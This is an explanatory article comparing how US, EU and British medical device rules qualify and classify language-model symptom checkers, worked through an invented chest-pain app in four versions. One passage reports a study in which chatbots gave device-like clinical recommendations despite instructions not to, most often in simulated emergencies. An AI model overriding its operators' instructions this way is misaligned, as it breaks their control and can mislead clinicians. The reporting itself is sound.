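# How medical device regulators classify and approve language-model symptom checkers

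## What a language-model symptom checker is and which rules can reach it

A symptom checker is software that takes a person's symptoms and returns possible conditions, advice or a suggested place of care. Health services and private companies offered these tools on websites and in phone apps well before chatbots. Much of their work is triage, which means sorting people by how urgently they need care and where they should get it. A tool under-triages when it advises less urgent care than a person needs, such as a routine appointment for someone having a heart attack, and over-triages when it advises more urgent care than needed. The harm from over-triage is mostly wasted hours in emergency departments, for the person and for everyone waiting behind them.

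A language-model symptom checker does this job with a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The person describes the problem in ordinary sentences and gets a reply in the same form. Many people already use general-purpose chatbots this way. *Summary* (2025), a background paper to a British call for evidence on AI in healthcare, cites a survey estimate that just under one person in ten uses them as their most frequent source for health and care. Medical device law covers some of these products but not others, and which ones it covers differs between the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom.

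### How the older tools work

The simplest design is a fixed question tree. Clinicians write the questions in advance, and each answer leads either to one further question or to a piece of advice. Someone who reports chest pain might next be asked about breathlessness, and if they answer yes, they might be told to call an ambulance. The same answers always lead to the same advice. A short script can run through every path. A tree of twenty yes-or-no questions has at most 2^20 paths, a little over a million, and real trees have far fewer because most questions come up only on some branches.

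Other older tools use a probabilistic disease model, a table of how common each condition is and how often each symptom occurs in people who have it. The program combines the two using Bayes' theorem. In an invented example, 10% of people with a tight chest have angina, 40% have acid reflux and 50% have a strained muscle. Climbing stairs makes the tightness worse in 80% of the angina cases, 10% of the reflux cases and 20% of the strains. If a user says that climbing stairs makes the tightness worse, the program multiplies each condition's starting share by the matching rate, which gives 0.08, 0.04 and 0.10, and divides each product by their total, 0.22. Angina rises from 10% to about 36%, while reflux drops from 40% to about 18% and strain from 50% to about 45%. The program then picks another question, usually the one most likely to distinguish between the conditions that are still plausible.

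The older tools can still give wrong answers, because the table may be wrong or the user may misread a question. But an engineer can find the number in the table that caused a bad answer and correct it.

### What changes with a language model

A large language model has no such table. It is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text, and it composes a reply one word fragment at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next fragment and then drawing one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, addressed devices that use generative AI in a discussion paper of August 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Generative AI is AI that produces new text, images or other content. According to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative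 AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency sees such devices as different because they can accept open-ended inputs, give variable outputs, perform many subtasks and change over time.

Because input is open-ended, nobody can list the cases in advance. A user may misspell a drug's name, leave out the symptom that matters most, or describe two illnesses at once. The trade publication MedTech Dive reported the FDA's view that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test. Testers can check every path through a question tree, but only a sample of the possible conversations with a language model.

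The same message can get different replies because the model draws each fragment of a reply at random, according to its probability. In a much simplified case, the model gives 90% to a reply that begins by sending the user to an emergency department and 10% to one that begins by suggesting a doctor's appointment that week. Of every 1,000 people who send the identical message, about 100 get the milder advice. Developers can lower a setting called temperature, which makes likely fragments even more likely to be drawn. Halving it from 1 to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to total 100%, so the 10% shrinks to about 1.2%, or 12 people in 1,000. Even at the lowest setting, a small difference in how two people word the same complaint can change the advice. One correct reply in a test is therefore weak evidence that later replies will also be correct.

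A question tree for sore throats handles only sore throats, but a language model that a company sells for explaining symptoms can also interpret a blood test, rank diagnoses or propose a dose, unless the company has built something to prevent it. A conversation can also move from one task to another without anyone planning it. Arnold & Porter give the example of a tool that starts with general information and becomes more directive as the exchange goes on.

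The last difference is that the product can change when its maker has done nothing. Many companies build on a foundation model, a general-purpose AI model that another company often supplies. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that these models may influence when a product refuses to answer, how it formats its output and which version is running, while the device maker may have limited access to information about them. A supplier's update could make a symptom checker more or less cautious overnight. The maker's own changes to prompts, safety filters or the reference material the model retrieves can do the same, but the maker knows about those. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reads the FDA's position as making the device maker, not the model's supplier,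 responsible for evaluating the finished device, whichever model it uses.

Some products combine the two designs. A language model turns the user's sentences into a list of symptoms, and an older disease model does the ranking. This makes the ranking inspectable again, but the language model can still list the wrong symptoms.

### The basic vocabulary

Whether the law treats a product as a medical device depends mostly on the purpose its maker presents it for. The term for this is "intended use" in American rules and "intended purpose" in European and British rules. For example, a thermometer sold for checking wine is a kitchen gadget, but it would be a medical device if the company sold it for detecting fever.

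Qualification determines whether a product is a medical device. If it is, classification assigns it to a risk class. The class largely determines how much evidence the maker needs and whether anyone outside the company checks it before sale.

Software as a medical device is software that has a medical purpose and is not part of a physical medical device. A symptom checker on an ordinary phone can be one. The program that runs an insulin pump is not, because regulators treat it as part of the pump.

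### The three regimes

In the United States, the FDA reviews devices itself, through its Center for Devices and Radiological Health. It sorts them into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). Most Class I devices go on sale without a review. For a moderate-risk device, the maker usually submits a 510(k), which compares the product with a similar one already on the market, or a De Novo request if it is a new kind of device. The FDA also chooses not to apply device requirements to certain low-risk products that are legally devices. This policy, called enforcement discretion, matters a good deal for symptom checkers.

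The European Union has one main law for devices, the Medical Device Regulation, but no single agency that approves them. For software above the lowest class, the maker hires a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices. The notified body examines the technical file and the maker's quality system and, if satisfied, issues a certificate. The maker can then put the CE mark on the product and sell it in every member state. National authorities, such as France's ANSM, monitor products once they are on sale and can act against unsafe ones.

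In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. According to *Summary*, makers of low-risk devices declare their own compliance, while approved bodies, the British counterpart of notified bodies, assess medium-risk and high-risk devices. The maker then registers the device with the MHRA before putting it on the market. Rules from June 2025 strengthened postmarket surveillance, which is the maker's duty to collect and act on evidence about a device after it goes on sale. They also require serious incidents to be reported to the MHRA. Northern Ireland follows the EU rules instead, so a device needs a CE mark there. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) presents an advisory commission's proposed changes to the British framework.

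### The example app

An invented app lets us compare the three systems on the same facts. A small company sells it to adults in all three markets and rents the foundation model from a larger firm. The app runs on an ordinary phone. Suppose a 58-year-old man types that his chest has felt tight since the morning, that stairs make it worse and that he feels slightly sick. The app has four versions, which receive the same message and differ only in what they return.

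| Version | Type of output | What the man sees |
|---|---|---|
| A | General information | An article-like answer on common causes of chest tightness and the warning signs doctors look for, the same for any reader |
| B | A place of care | Advice to go to an emergency department now |
| C | A ranked list of likely conditions | Angina or a heart attack first, then acid reflux, then muscle strain |
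| D | A treatment suggestion | Advice on which medicine to take, and how much |

In a variant for professionals, a triage nurse on a telephone advice line types in what the caller reports, sees the output of version B or C with the reasons for it, and decides what to tell the caller. The type of user matters legally because American law excludes some software for health professionals from the definition of a device (the decision-support exclusion). According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA is also considering whether functions for patients carry greater risk, because patients may be less able to judge whether an output is reliable.

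The four versions are easy to tell apart on paper but may not be in use. After reading version A's article, the man can ask whether he should go to hospital, and the model may well answer him. Version A would then have done what version B is meant to do. The regulatory question then includes whether the company intended this and what it did to prevent it. The steps that follow, which are qualification, classification, evidence and monitoring, apply each regime's rules to these same versions.

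### Which documents bind, and which do not

Laws, guidance, discussion papers and commission reports on generative AI in medicine differ greatly in legal force, but a developer searching for the rules will often find them listed together.

| Legal force | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute or regulation (binding) | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and the FDA's regulations under it | Medical Device Regulation; AI Act | Medical Devices Regulations 2002, with the surveillance rules of June 2025; EU device rules in Northern Ireland |
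| Guidance (how regulators read the law) | FDA guidance on clinical decision support, updated January 2026, and on device software | Medical Device Coordination Group guidance on software | MHRA guidance on software and apps |
| Discussion paper (questions for comment) | FDA paper on generative AI devices, 18 August 2026 | | |
| Advisory report (recommendations to government) | | | National Commission's report for the MHRA, 10 September 2026 |

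Guidance does not bind a company the way a statute does. A company can depart from it by showing that its product meets the law another way, though a small company will rarely want to argue this with its reviewer.

The FDA's discussion paper has less force than guidance. The FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change of policy and sets no expectations for the evidence in future submissions. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in the paper, on risk assessment, evaluation before sale, monitoring after sale, files that foundation-model developers could submit to the agency, and AI agents. The agency does not address whether existing law would allow the approaches under discussion. Lenz thinks the ideas for evaluation before sale appear to fit existing processes, while those for control after sale may need new legal powers.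 A more basic gap for the example app is that, according to Covington, the paper leaves open which generative functions count as devices.

Comments on the FDA's 2026 paper closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a professional society for regulatory staff, reports more than 500 comments, and Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that the agency plans to develop a policy. That may take a while. Covington points out that the FDA issued its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later. Meanwhile, the agency made policy case by case. In 2020 it authorised the first predetermined change control plans, which let a maker make specified changes without a new submission, several years before Congress gave it express authority. A developer therefore cannot cite the 2026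 paper as a rule but would be unwise to ignore it, since reviewers may raise the same questions about a product well before any guidance exists.

The British report is also advice. The MHRA launched the National Commission on 26 September 2025 to advise on how regulation of AI in healthcare should change, and the Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. According to MHRA's *What the National Commission’s recommendations mean for you* (2026), the Commission's central conclusion is that regulation must become more proportionate, cover a product's whole life and extend across the health system. MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 6 October, accepts all 44 recommendations, though the MHRA page that carries the report still describes the response as forthcoming.

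Acceptance commits the government politically, but it does not amend the 2002 Regulations. Under the timetable in Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), the MHRA is due to issue draft guidance by December 2026 on how makers should manage changes to AI devices. There was no clear sign of that draft in the first days of the month. A full roadmap is due by spring 2027. The consultation on how to qualify and classify AI devices, which bears most directly on the example app, is due in 2027. Until it produces new law, a developer in Great Britain has to work from the existing regulations.

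## Deciding whether the product is a medical device

The American, European and British definitions of a medical device are almost the same. Each covers software whose maker intends it for diagnosing, preventing or treating disease, so versions B, C and D of the example app would probably be devices under all three definitions. The outcomes still differ because Congress, the FDA and the MHRA have made different exceptions. An American exception can exempt a tool from device law if it is for nurses but not if it is for patients, while a British exception seems to exempt the tool for patients but not the one for nurses.

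### United States: how the FDA establishes intent

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act's definition of a device includes articles "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions" or in curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. Software can meet this definition unless section 520(o) excludes it. The FDA assesses each function separately, so one app can contain both device and non-device functions.

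The FDA determines what a product's maker intends under 21 CFR 801.4. The current wording, in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, refers to the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the labelling. The FDA can infer this intent from what they say, including advertising and salespeople's remarks, from the product's design, and from the circumstances in which they distribute it. A company that trains its model on triage conversations has therefore created some evidence of intent, even if its website says "for information only".

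Leaving a use out of the labelling and advertising may not help the company either, because the FDA can also point to a use that the company knows about. Under the regulation, a firm does not intend a new use merely because it knows that health care providers use its device that way. But this exception covers only devices that the FDA has already cleared, approved, authorised or exempted from premarket notification. Version A has none of these statuses and its users are patients, so the exception does not seem to apply. If the company's logs show thousands of people asking version A whether to go to hospital, and the model answering them, the FDA could cite the logs as evidence of intended use.

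The reference to design was added in 2021. FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) still has the older wording in a footnote, so a developer who copies the definition from there will miss that reference, which is the part that matters most for a language model.

The same policy lists many kinds of software that the FDA does not consider devices, including libraries of disease descriptions and first-aid encyclopedias. The list also covers software for general patient education, even if it filters the information to suit the patient, provided that it performs no clinical assessment. Version A fits this description as long as it sticks to its article. It could also show the man a map of nearby hospitals, because software that finds the closest medical facility is on the list, but it cannot tell him that he needs to go to a hospital.

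Versions B, C and D meet the definition because they analyse what this man typed and return a conclusion about his case. The next question is whether any exception applies.

### The decision-support exclusion

Congress took some decision-support software out of the definition in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. A function has to meet all four of the statutory criteria, which the FDA, in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), interprets at length:

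1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test on a sample, or a pattern or signal from a system such as an ECG.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when they decide about a patient.

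Typed symptoms are compatible with the first two criteria. A patient app fails the third because its user is not a health care professional. The fourth also requires a health care professional, so explanations on the screen cannot fix the problem. The FDA states without qualification that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. One of its examples is an app that calculates an insulin dose for someone with diabetes.

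The nurse variant comes closer to meeting the criteria. The FDA defines a health care professional as anyone whom a state or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified to provide care, and gives registered nurses as an example. An unlicensed call handler would presumably not count, so a telephone service could change its software's legal status by changing who uses it. If the nurse uploads a caller's photo of a rash for the software to analyse, however, the function fails the first criterion, because the FDA treats even an ordinary picture as a medical image once software analyses it for a medical purpose.

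Under the third criterion, the software may offer the nurse options, including a prioritised list, but may not issue a specific directive. For the fourth, which takes more work to meet, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the company developed and validated the algorithm, what data it used and how the product performed in clinical studies. It also recommends that the output flag missing or unexpected patient information. The fourth criterion is difficult for a language model because the fluent reasons it can produce on request are further output from the same model, and a nurse can hardly check them unless the product also identifies the guideline or study behind the advice.

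The main obstacle for the nurse variant is time. The FDA does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. Its paired examples show roughly which software this rules out. Software that assigns patients with chronic low back pain to a care pathway can escape enforcement, but software that does this for acute back pain after an injury is a device under active oversight. Software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events can also escape enforcement, but not if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. Based on these examples, a tool that helps a nurse decide about a 58-year-old man whose chest has felt tight since the morning is pretty clearly a device.

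The company cannot rely on the software to restrict the tool to non-urgent calls, because identifying those calls is triage and requires assessing each one. A nurse could screen out the emergencies first and use the software only for the remaining calls. That might work for a clinic's back-pain line, but on a general advice line it would remove much of the reason for buying the product.

### What changed in January 2026

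The FDA revised its decision-support guidance on 6 January 2026 without first seeking comments, and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. It also revised its wellness guidance on 6 January. The commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the two revisions as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

The FDA has loosened its policy on professional tools somewhat. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a doctor one answer instead of a list failed the third criterion, which seemed to oblige developers to pad the list even when only one option made sense. The FDA now does not intend to enforce device requirements against a function that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the function meets the other criteria. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the agency did not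 reinterpret the statute. Such functions still fail the third criterion, so the FDA could later decide to enforce the requirements. They also note that the FDA deleted a statement that risk scores fail the third criterion, and that it now seems to expect less detailed disclosure under the fourth.

The FDA mostly just moved its limit on urgent decisions from its interpretation of the third criterion to its interpretation of the fourth. In an analysis of the revision, Covington concludes that the overall approach stays the same. The FDA did not define when a decision is time-critical or explain how a developer should establish that only one option is clinically appropriate. The developer of a nurse-facing version that returns only "emergency department" would face both uncertainties.

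The revision changed nothing for patient-facing tools. Before 2022, the FDA had proposed in draft guidance not to enforce device requirements for some consumer decision support. It dropped this proposal from the 2022 version and did not restore it in 2026, and Covington notes that symptom checkers and health chatbots got no new or clarified policy. The guidance also doesn't address generative AI, although the publicity was about AI. Almost the only mention of AI is of "AI/ML techniques" as one method that a maker might describe to users.

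### The wellness policy

Section 520(o) also excludes software for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle", if it is unrelated to diagnosing, curing, mitigating, preventing or treating a disease. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) sets out a broader policy for low-risk wellness products. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* explains that some wellness software is not a device by statute, while other products are covered only by the agency's decision not to enforce device requirements.

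Makers can claim that their products help with fitness, sleep, stress or weight. They can mention a chronic disease only if people generally accept that healthy living makes a difference to it, as in a claim that exercise may help reduce the risk of high blood pressure. The January revision mainly concerned wearables. A watch that estimates blood pressure may now count as a wellness product if, among other conditions, its maker has validated the estimates and intends them solely for wellness. Gonzalez and Newberger think this reverses the position the FDA took in a warning letter to WHOOP, which makes such wearables.

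Version B does not qualify as a wellness product, although the revision now lets such products tell users that seeing a professional could be helpful when a reading falls outside the wellness range. The notice may not name a disease, call the reading abnormal or recommend treatment, and a product loses its wellness status if it prompts a specific clinical action. "Go to an emergency department now" is such a prompt. A tool for chest pain is also hard to describe as encouraging a healthy lifestyle. Versions C and D fail more obviously because they name diseases or medicines. Version A does not qualify either, because it discusses heart attacks, but it does not need wellness status.

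### Devices that the FDA leaves alone

Enforcement discretion is the most important exception for American symptom checkers. The FDA's 2022 software policy lists functions that get this treatment, and two of the entries nearly describe the example app. One covers software that uses a checklist of common signs and symptoms to provide a list of possible conditions and advice on when to consult a professional. The other covers software that uses a symptom questionnaire to recommend the most appropriate type of health care facility. The FDA still listed both on its website in May 2026.

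Version B is close to the second entry, except that the man types a sentence instead of filling in a questionnaire. It is unclear whether that difference matters. The policy dates from 2013, when the FDA presumably had fixed question trees in mind. The FDA is lenient because it considers the risk low, which is easier to believe of a script that always gives the same advice than of a model that gives one caller in ten a milder answer. Still, version B has a decent case for leniency under the policy's current wording.

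Version C is harder to classify. In the same policy, the FDA says it oversees software that analyses a patient's own information and gives a "patient-specific diagnosis or treatment recommendations". The FDA therefore oversees apps that diagnose but not those that only list some possible conditions, and a ranked list with angina or a heart attack at the top falls somewhere in between. The more history the app collects and the more confident its ranking, the more the list looks like a diagnosis. An unranked list with advice to see a doctor would be legally safer, though perhaps less useful to the man. Version D's developer has no similar argument for avoiding oversight, because the FDA's general category for patients covers only functions that help them manage a condition without suggesting a specific treatment.

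The FDA may already have moved the line between tolerated symptom checkers and regulated decision support. According to Covington, the agency planned to revise the software policy in fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September, and the revision could address that line. A company that relies on either entry should check the current text first. The FDA can also start enforcing against version B without any new law.

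### European Union: the decision steps

Article 2(1) of the Medical Device Regulation covers software that the manufacturer intends for the diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis, treatment or alleviation of disease, among other medical purposes. The intended purpose comes from the label, the instructions, the promotional material and the manufacturer's clinical evaluation. A recital to the Regulation adds that general-purpose software is not a device, even in a healthcare setting, and neither is software for lifestyle and well-being. The Regulation has no exclusion for professional decision support, and Europe has no equivalent of the FDA's published list of devices for which it chooses not to enforce its requirements.

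The Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of representatives of the member states, explains how to apply this definition to software in its guidance MDCG 2019-11, which it revised in June 2025. The guidance uses a decision tree. The developer first confirms that the product is software and that it is neither an accessory nor a program that drives medical hardware. The next three steps are the ones that matter for a symptom checker. The software is a medical device in its own right only if it does more with data than store, archive, communicate or simply search it, does this for the benefit of individual patients, and has one of the medical purposes in the definition.

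A simple search retrieves records or information that match a query. A search that interprets what it finds, for example by identifying medical findings in a health record, is no longer simple. If version A looked up a stored article under "chest tightness", it would leave the decision tree at this step. A language model that writes a new article arguably does more than search, so version A probably has to go on to the next step. It leaves the tree there because the Group does not regard generic material, such as medical atlases or treatment pathways not directed at anyone in particular, as benefiting individual patients.

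It matters a lot that version A gives every reader the same article. If the model adjusts its answer because the man is 58 and stairs make his symptoms worse, the output is about him, and the product can no longer avoid being classified as a medical device on this basis. Language models tailor their answers by default, so the company has to build something to prevent it.

Versions C and D pass all three steps fairly easily. The EU's Court of Justice considered a program much like version D in the *Snitem* case of 2017, under the directive that preceded the Regulation. It held that a prescribing program was a medical device if it used a patient's own data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses, even if it never acted on the body.

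Version B is probably a device. The company's best chance of avoiding that result is to argue, at the last decision step, that naming a place of care is logistics, much like giving directions, and has no medical purpose. This does not seem very persuasive, because the app can choose an emergency department over a pharmacy only by estimating how likely it is that something dangerous is happening, and the man will take its answer as a judgement about his chest. Neither Article 2(1) nor the decision steps contain an exception for software that shows only the destination and not the judgement behind it. If version B is a device, its class depends on Rule 11, the classification rule for software.

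Putting a nurse between the app and the patient makes little difference to whether the app is a medical device. MDCG 2019-11 treats decision-support software as a standard example of a device when it combines medical knowledge with a patient's data to make recommendations about that patient, whoever reads them.

### Great Britain: the symptom-checker appendix

The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 use a slightly older definition, which covers diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, treatment and alleviation of disease but omits the EU definition's prediction and prognosis. The difference hardly matters for a product that deals with complaints people already have. The MHRA also seems to consider it minor, since the worked examples in its latest software guidance use the longer European list.

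Great Britain is unusual in having official guidance on this exact type of product. MHRA's *Appendix 1* is a single page on software into which lay users enter symptoms, and it acknowledges that some of these products use AI chatbots. It sorts the possible functions as follows:

| May be a device | Unlikely to be a device |
|---|---|
| Returns a subset of the conditions that match the symptoms | Offers only reference information about the conditions |
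| Shows how likely a match is | Lists every matching condition, in an order unrelated to likelihood |
| Recommends treatment, including first aid | Only signposts the user to care, such as a GP or A&E |
| Filters by red flag, severity or probability | |

In Great Britain, version A is unlikely to be a device and versions C and D are likely to be devices, much as in the EU. Version B, which tells a man with chest tightness where to go, is also unlikely to be a device there, though it is one in the United States and probably one in the EU. The company could probably sell version B without device certification in Great Britain but not in Northern Ireland, where the EU rules apply.

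The MHRA does not explain its reasoning, but perhaps it sees version B as doing much the same thing as a receptionist at a surgery. The result is strange in terms of risk. Under-triage is the most dangerous mistake a symptom checker can make, and version B can make it just as easily as version C. The mistake can also be harder to notice in version B, because the man never sees which conditions the app considered.

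Version B's status depends on the word "only". If the man asks why he should go to hospital and the model mentions his heart, the app has started to match symptoms to conditions, so version B has to refuse a reasonable question to keep its status. For the complete-list exception, the MHRA suggests alphabetical order, so a version C redesigned to fit it would show the man acid reflux before angina. Even then it might not qualify, because the exception requires all the conditions, and a language model that names only the plausible ones returns a subset. The MHRA also gives a list of indicative words and phrases. It includes "triage" and "differential diagnosis" but also "health information", so the list alone does little to decide whether a product is a device.

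The appendix is still current. MHRA's *Medical devices* (2014), the web page for its software guidance, still listed it on 5 December 2026, although the MHRA last updated the page in July 2023. The appendix is only guidance, and the word "unlikely" leaves room for exceptions. The MHRA plans a consultation on qualification for 2027, which would be an obvious time to reconsider signposting.

### How the MHRA reasons about language models

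The MHRA first took a position on these products in March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, in a short blog post titled *Large Language Models and software as a medical device*. The agency wrote that a general-purpose model was unlikely to be a medical device if its developer made no medical claims, but that a model developed, adapted or directed for a medical purpose was likely to be one. The example app is in the second group because the company directed a general model to check symptoms. There is a separate dispute about whether the position on general-purpose models still suits chatbots that millions of people consult about their health. The post has no legal force and is now mainly of historical interest.

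The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), published on 29 July, is a better guide to current thinking. It concerns AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes, but much of its argument also applies to symptom checkers. Two of its nine worked examples involve the same scribe, which summarises a conversation for the doctor to correct. The scribe is not a medical device in the first example, but it becomes one in the other solely because the maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". Another scribe has an optional feature that suggests diagnoses, with a warning that the feature does not replace traditional diagnosis. The MHRA considers it a device despite the warning, because a general disclaimer cannot cancel a medical claim that the maker makes or implies elsewhere.

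The MHRA also addresses the case where version A starts to behave like version B. Misuse and unintended outputs do not by themselves give a product a new intended purpose. However, the agency expects manufacturers to design products that behave consistently with their stated purpose, and to consider what a reasonable user would expect from the way the product is presented. This seems somewhat more lenient than the American regulation, under which a company's knowledge of an unadvertised use can count as evidence of intent. A British version A that occasionally behaves like version B, despite sensible efforts to prevent it, should not gain a new intended purpose. A product that answers the hospital question every time is harder to defend, because the manufacturer would struggle to show that the output was unintended.

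In Great Britain, the nurse variant is more likely to be a device than one might expect. Software that gives a professional only reference information may fall outside the definition, because professionals rely on their own knowledge. But in the July guidance the MHRA classes a product that suggests diagnoses to a clinician as a device, which covers a nurse reading version C's list. Version B's advice is a less certain case. The appendix covers software for lay users, so its exception for signposting does not obviously extend to a nurse, and under the July guidance, recommendations that go beyond administrative support may make a product a device. If this reading is right, advice that is unlikely to be a device function when the patient reads it may well be one when a nurse does. The MHRA could reasonably decide otherwise, so a company planning this product should ask the regulator.

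### Results for the example app

In the table, "not enforced" refers to the FDA's enforcement discretion. The British column applies to England, Scotland and Wales.

| Version and user | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, general information, patient | Not a device | Not a device if the answer is the same for every reader | Unlikely to be a device |
| B, place of care, patient | Device, probably not enforced | Probably a device | Unlikely to be a device if it only signposts |
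| C, ranked conditions, patient | Device, enforcement uncertain | Device | Likely to be a device |
| D, treatment suggestion, patient | Device, enforced | Device | Likely to be a device |
| B, place of care, nurse | Device for urgent symptoms; otherwise possibly excluded or not enforced | Probably a device | Uncertain, possibly a device |
| C, ranked conditions, nurse | Device for urgent symptoms; otherwise possibly excluded or not enforced | Device | Likely to be a device |

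## How products stay outside device law, and when that fails

Version A stays outside device law by giving every reader the same article, but few companies would want to sell something that limited. A company with a more useful product needs another argument that the product is not a device. It can add a disclaimer, present the product as a wellness tool, name clinicians as the users, or limit the output to information and signposting. It can also put an unregulated chat next to a regulated function, or argue that the product is general-purpose, as the makers of the big chatbots do. All of these arguments have some basis in law, but any of them can fail because of what the company builds or advertises.

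### Disclaimers and wellness claims

A disclaimer can affect whether a product counts as a device, because intended use depends partly on what the maker says about the product. A wellness claim has firmer support, at least under American wellness rules. Whoop tried both a disclaimer and a wellness claim to stay outside device law.

In 2025 Whoop was selling, without FDA clearance, a feature that gave users a daily blood pressure estimate, Blood Pressure Insights. Whoop told the agency that the feature was not for diagnosis and that the healthy-lifestyle exclusion covered it. The FDA rejected both arguments in a warning letter of 14 July 2025 (*WHOOP, Inc*, 2025).

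The FDA relied mainly on the type of output. It considers a blood pressure estimate "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so in its view a maker that offers one intends a medical use even if it never mentions a disease. The agency also cited the design, including a colour-coded gauge with a target range, and Whoop's remark that higher blood pressure may indicate poor sleep. It decided that the disclaimers did not outweigh these facts, and cited people who were using the feature to monitor their hypertension as evidence that the disclaimers did not work.

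The wellness policy would not have covered Whoop either, because the FDA did not consider the risk low. A falsely low reading could reassure someone with high blood pressure and delay their treatment, which is much the same harm as under-triage. By this reasoning, version C of the example app would have a weaker case than Whoop, because it names a heart attack while Whoop only showed a number.

The letter was controversial. Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025), in *Blood Pressure Rising*, called the FDA's approach aggressive and noted that the US health secretary had told a congressional committee only weeks earlier that he wanted all Americans to use wearables. Whoop refused to disable the feature, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025). The FDA loosened its wellness guidance in January 2026 and closed the case in June. In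 its closeout letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2026), the agency said it did not intend to enforce device requirements for the feature "as modified", citing the updated guidance and Whoop's changes to the product and its labelling.

SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature* quotes Whoop's chief executive, Will Ahmed, who linked the outcome to the company's belief that people should have access to wellness information. The FDA conceded less than his comment suggests. It limited its letter to the modified feature, did not accept that the original had never been a device, and withdrew nothing it had written about disclaimers. Whoop's success does little for symptom checkers, because the new leniency covers blood pressure estimates under certain conditions, not advice about chest pain.

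### Naming a clinician as the user

This argument works mainly in the United States, because neither the EU nor Great Britain has an equivalent of the decision-support exclusion. TORTUS, an AI scribe for health professionals, is already a medical device in Great Britain, where its maker has declared it Class I, the lowest risk class. The product came up in MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, a report on a discussion held on 5 February 2026. It is difficult to decide when TORTUS's help with notes becomes help with diagnosis, which would probably move it to a higher class.

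Participants also described a "reliance bias paradox". Clinicians who find the scribe usually right may stop checking its notes, even though those checks are one reason the product is considered safe. The American exclusion has the same weakness, because it requires only that a nurse can review the basis for a recommendation, and a nurse who has seen 500 good recommendations may stop reviewing them.

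The exclusion also depends on the software's output, and a language model may produce output that the exclusion doesn't cover. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) simulated a clinician asking two popular models for help in a range of scenarios. Both models readily gave answers with the features that make decision support a device under the FDA's guidance. The 2024 preprint, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, specifies that they did so despite instructions to stay within the FDA's guidelines. Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* reports that this happened most often in simulated emergencies.

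That is a bad result for the nurse variant of the example app, because emergencies are also where the FDA does not accept the exclusion. But the study used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. It also measured only the form of the answers, not their correctness, so a device-like answer could still have been good advice. A written instruction is a fairly weak control, and a company could add a separate filter to check each answer before the nurse sees it.

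### Information that turns into advice

An article on a site such as WebMD stays outside device law because it is not about any particular patient. A chatbot with access to someone's health records is different because it tailors its answers to that person, as Quincy Martin and Alex Peile, a student fellow and a law student at Harvard, point out in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*.

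The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper discusses this change at some length, but only for functions that are already devices. The agency treats directiveness (how strongly an output pushes the user towards an action) as a continuum. According to Hall Render, an output can become more directive by being more specific, personal or action-oriented, even if it avoids words like "recommend" and "should". A company therefore can't make version B non-directive by rewording "go to an emergency department" as "people with these symptoms are usually seen in an emergency department".

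Adding "talk to your doctor" may not help either. Hall Render reports the FDA's position in those cautious terms, while the consultancy Innolitics, in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), reads the FDA as saying that the phrase does not make an action-directing output any less directive. For example, version D would still be giving the man a dose if it also told him to see his doctor. The cautious reading is safer to rely on, but under either reading, developers can't count on the phrase to keep a product outside device law.

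Long conversations make this harder to control. Suppose the man asks version A what can cause a tight chest, and gets an article. He then asks which of those causes get worse on stairs, and the model mentions angina. Next he says he is 58 and feels sick, and asks whether it can wait until Monday. Unless the model refuses, its reply is now advice about his case, although no single step looked like a change of purpose. Innolitics reports that the FDA would assess how the model behaves over the course of realistic conversations, so testing only first replies would not be enough.

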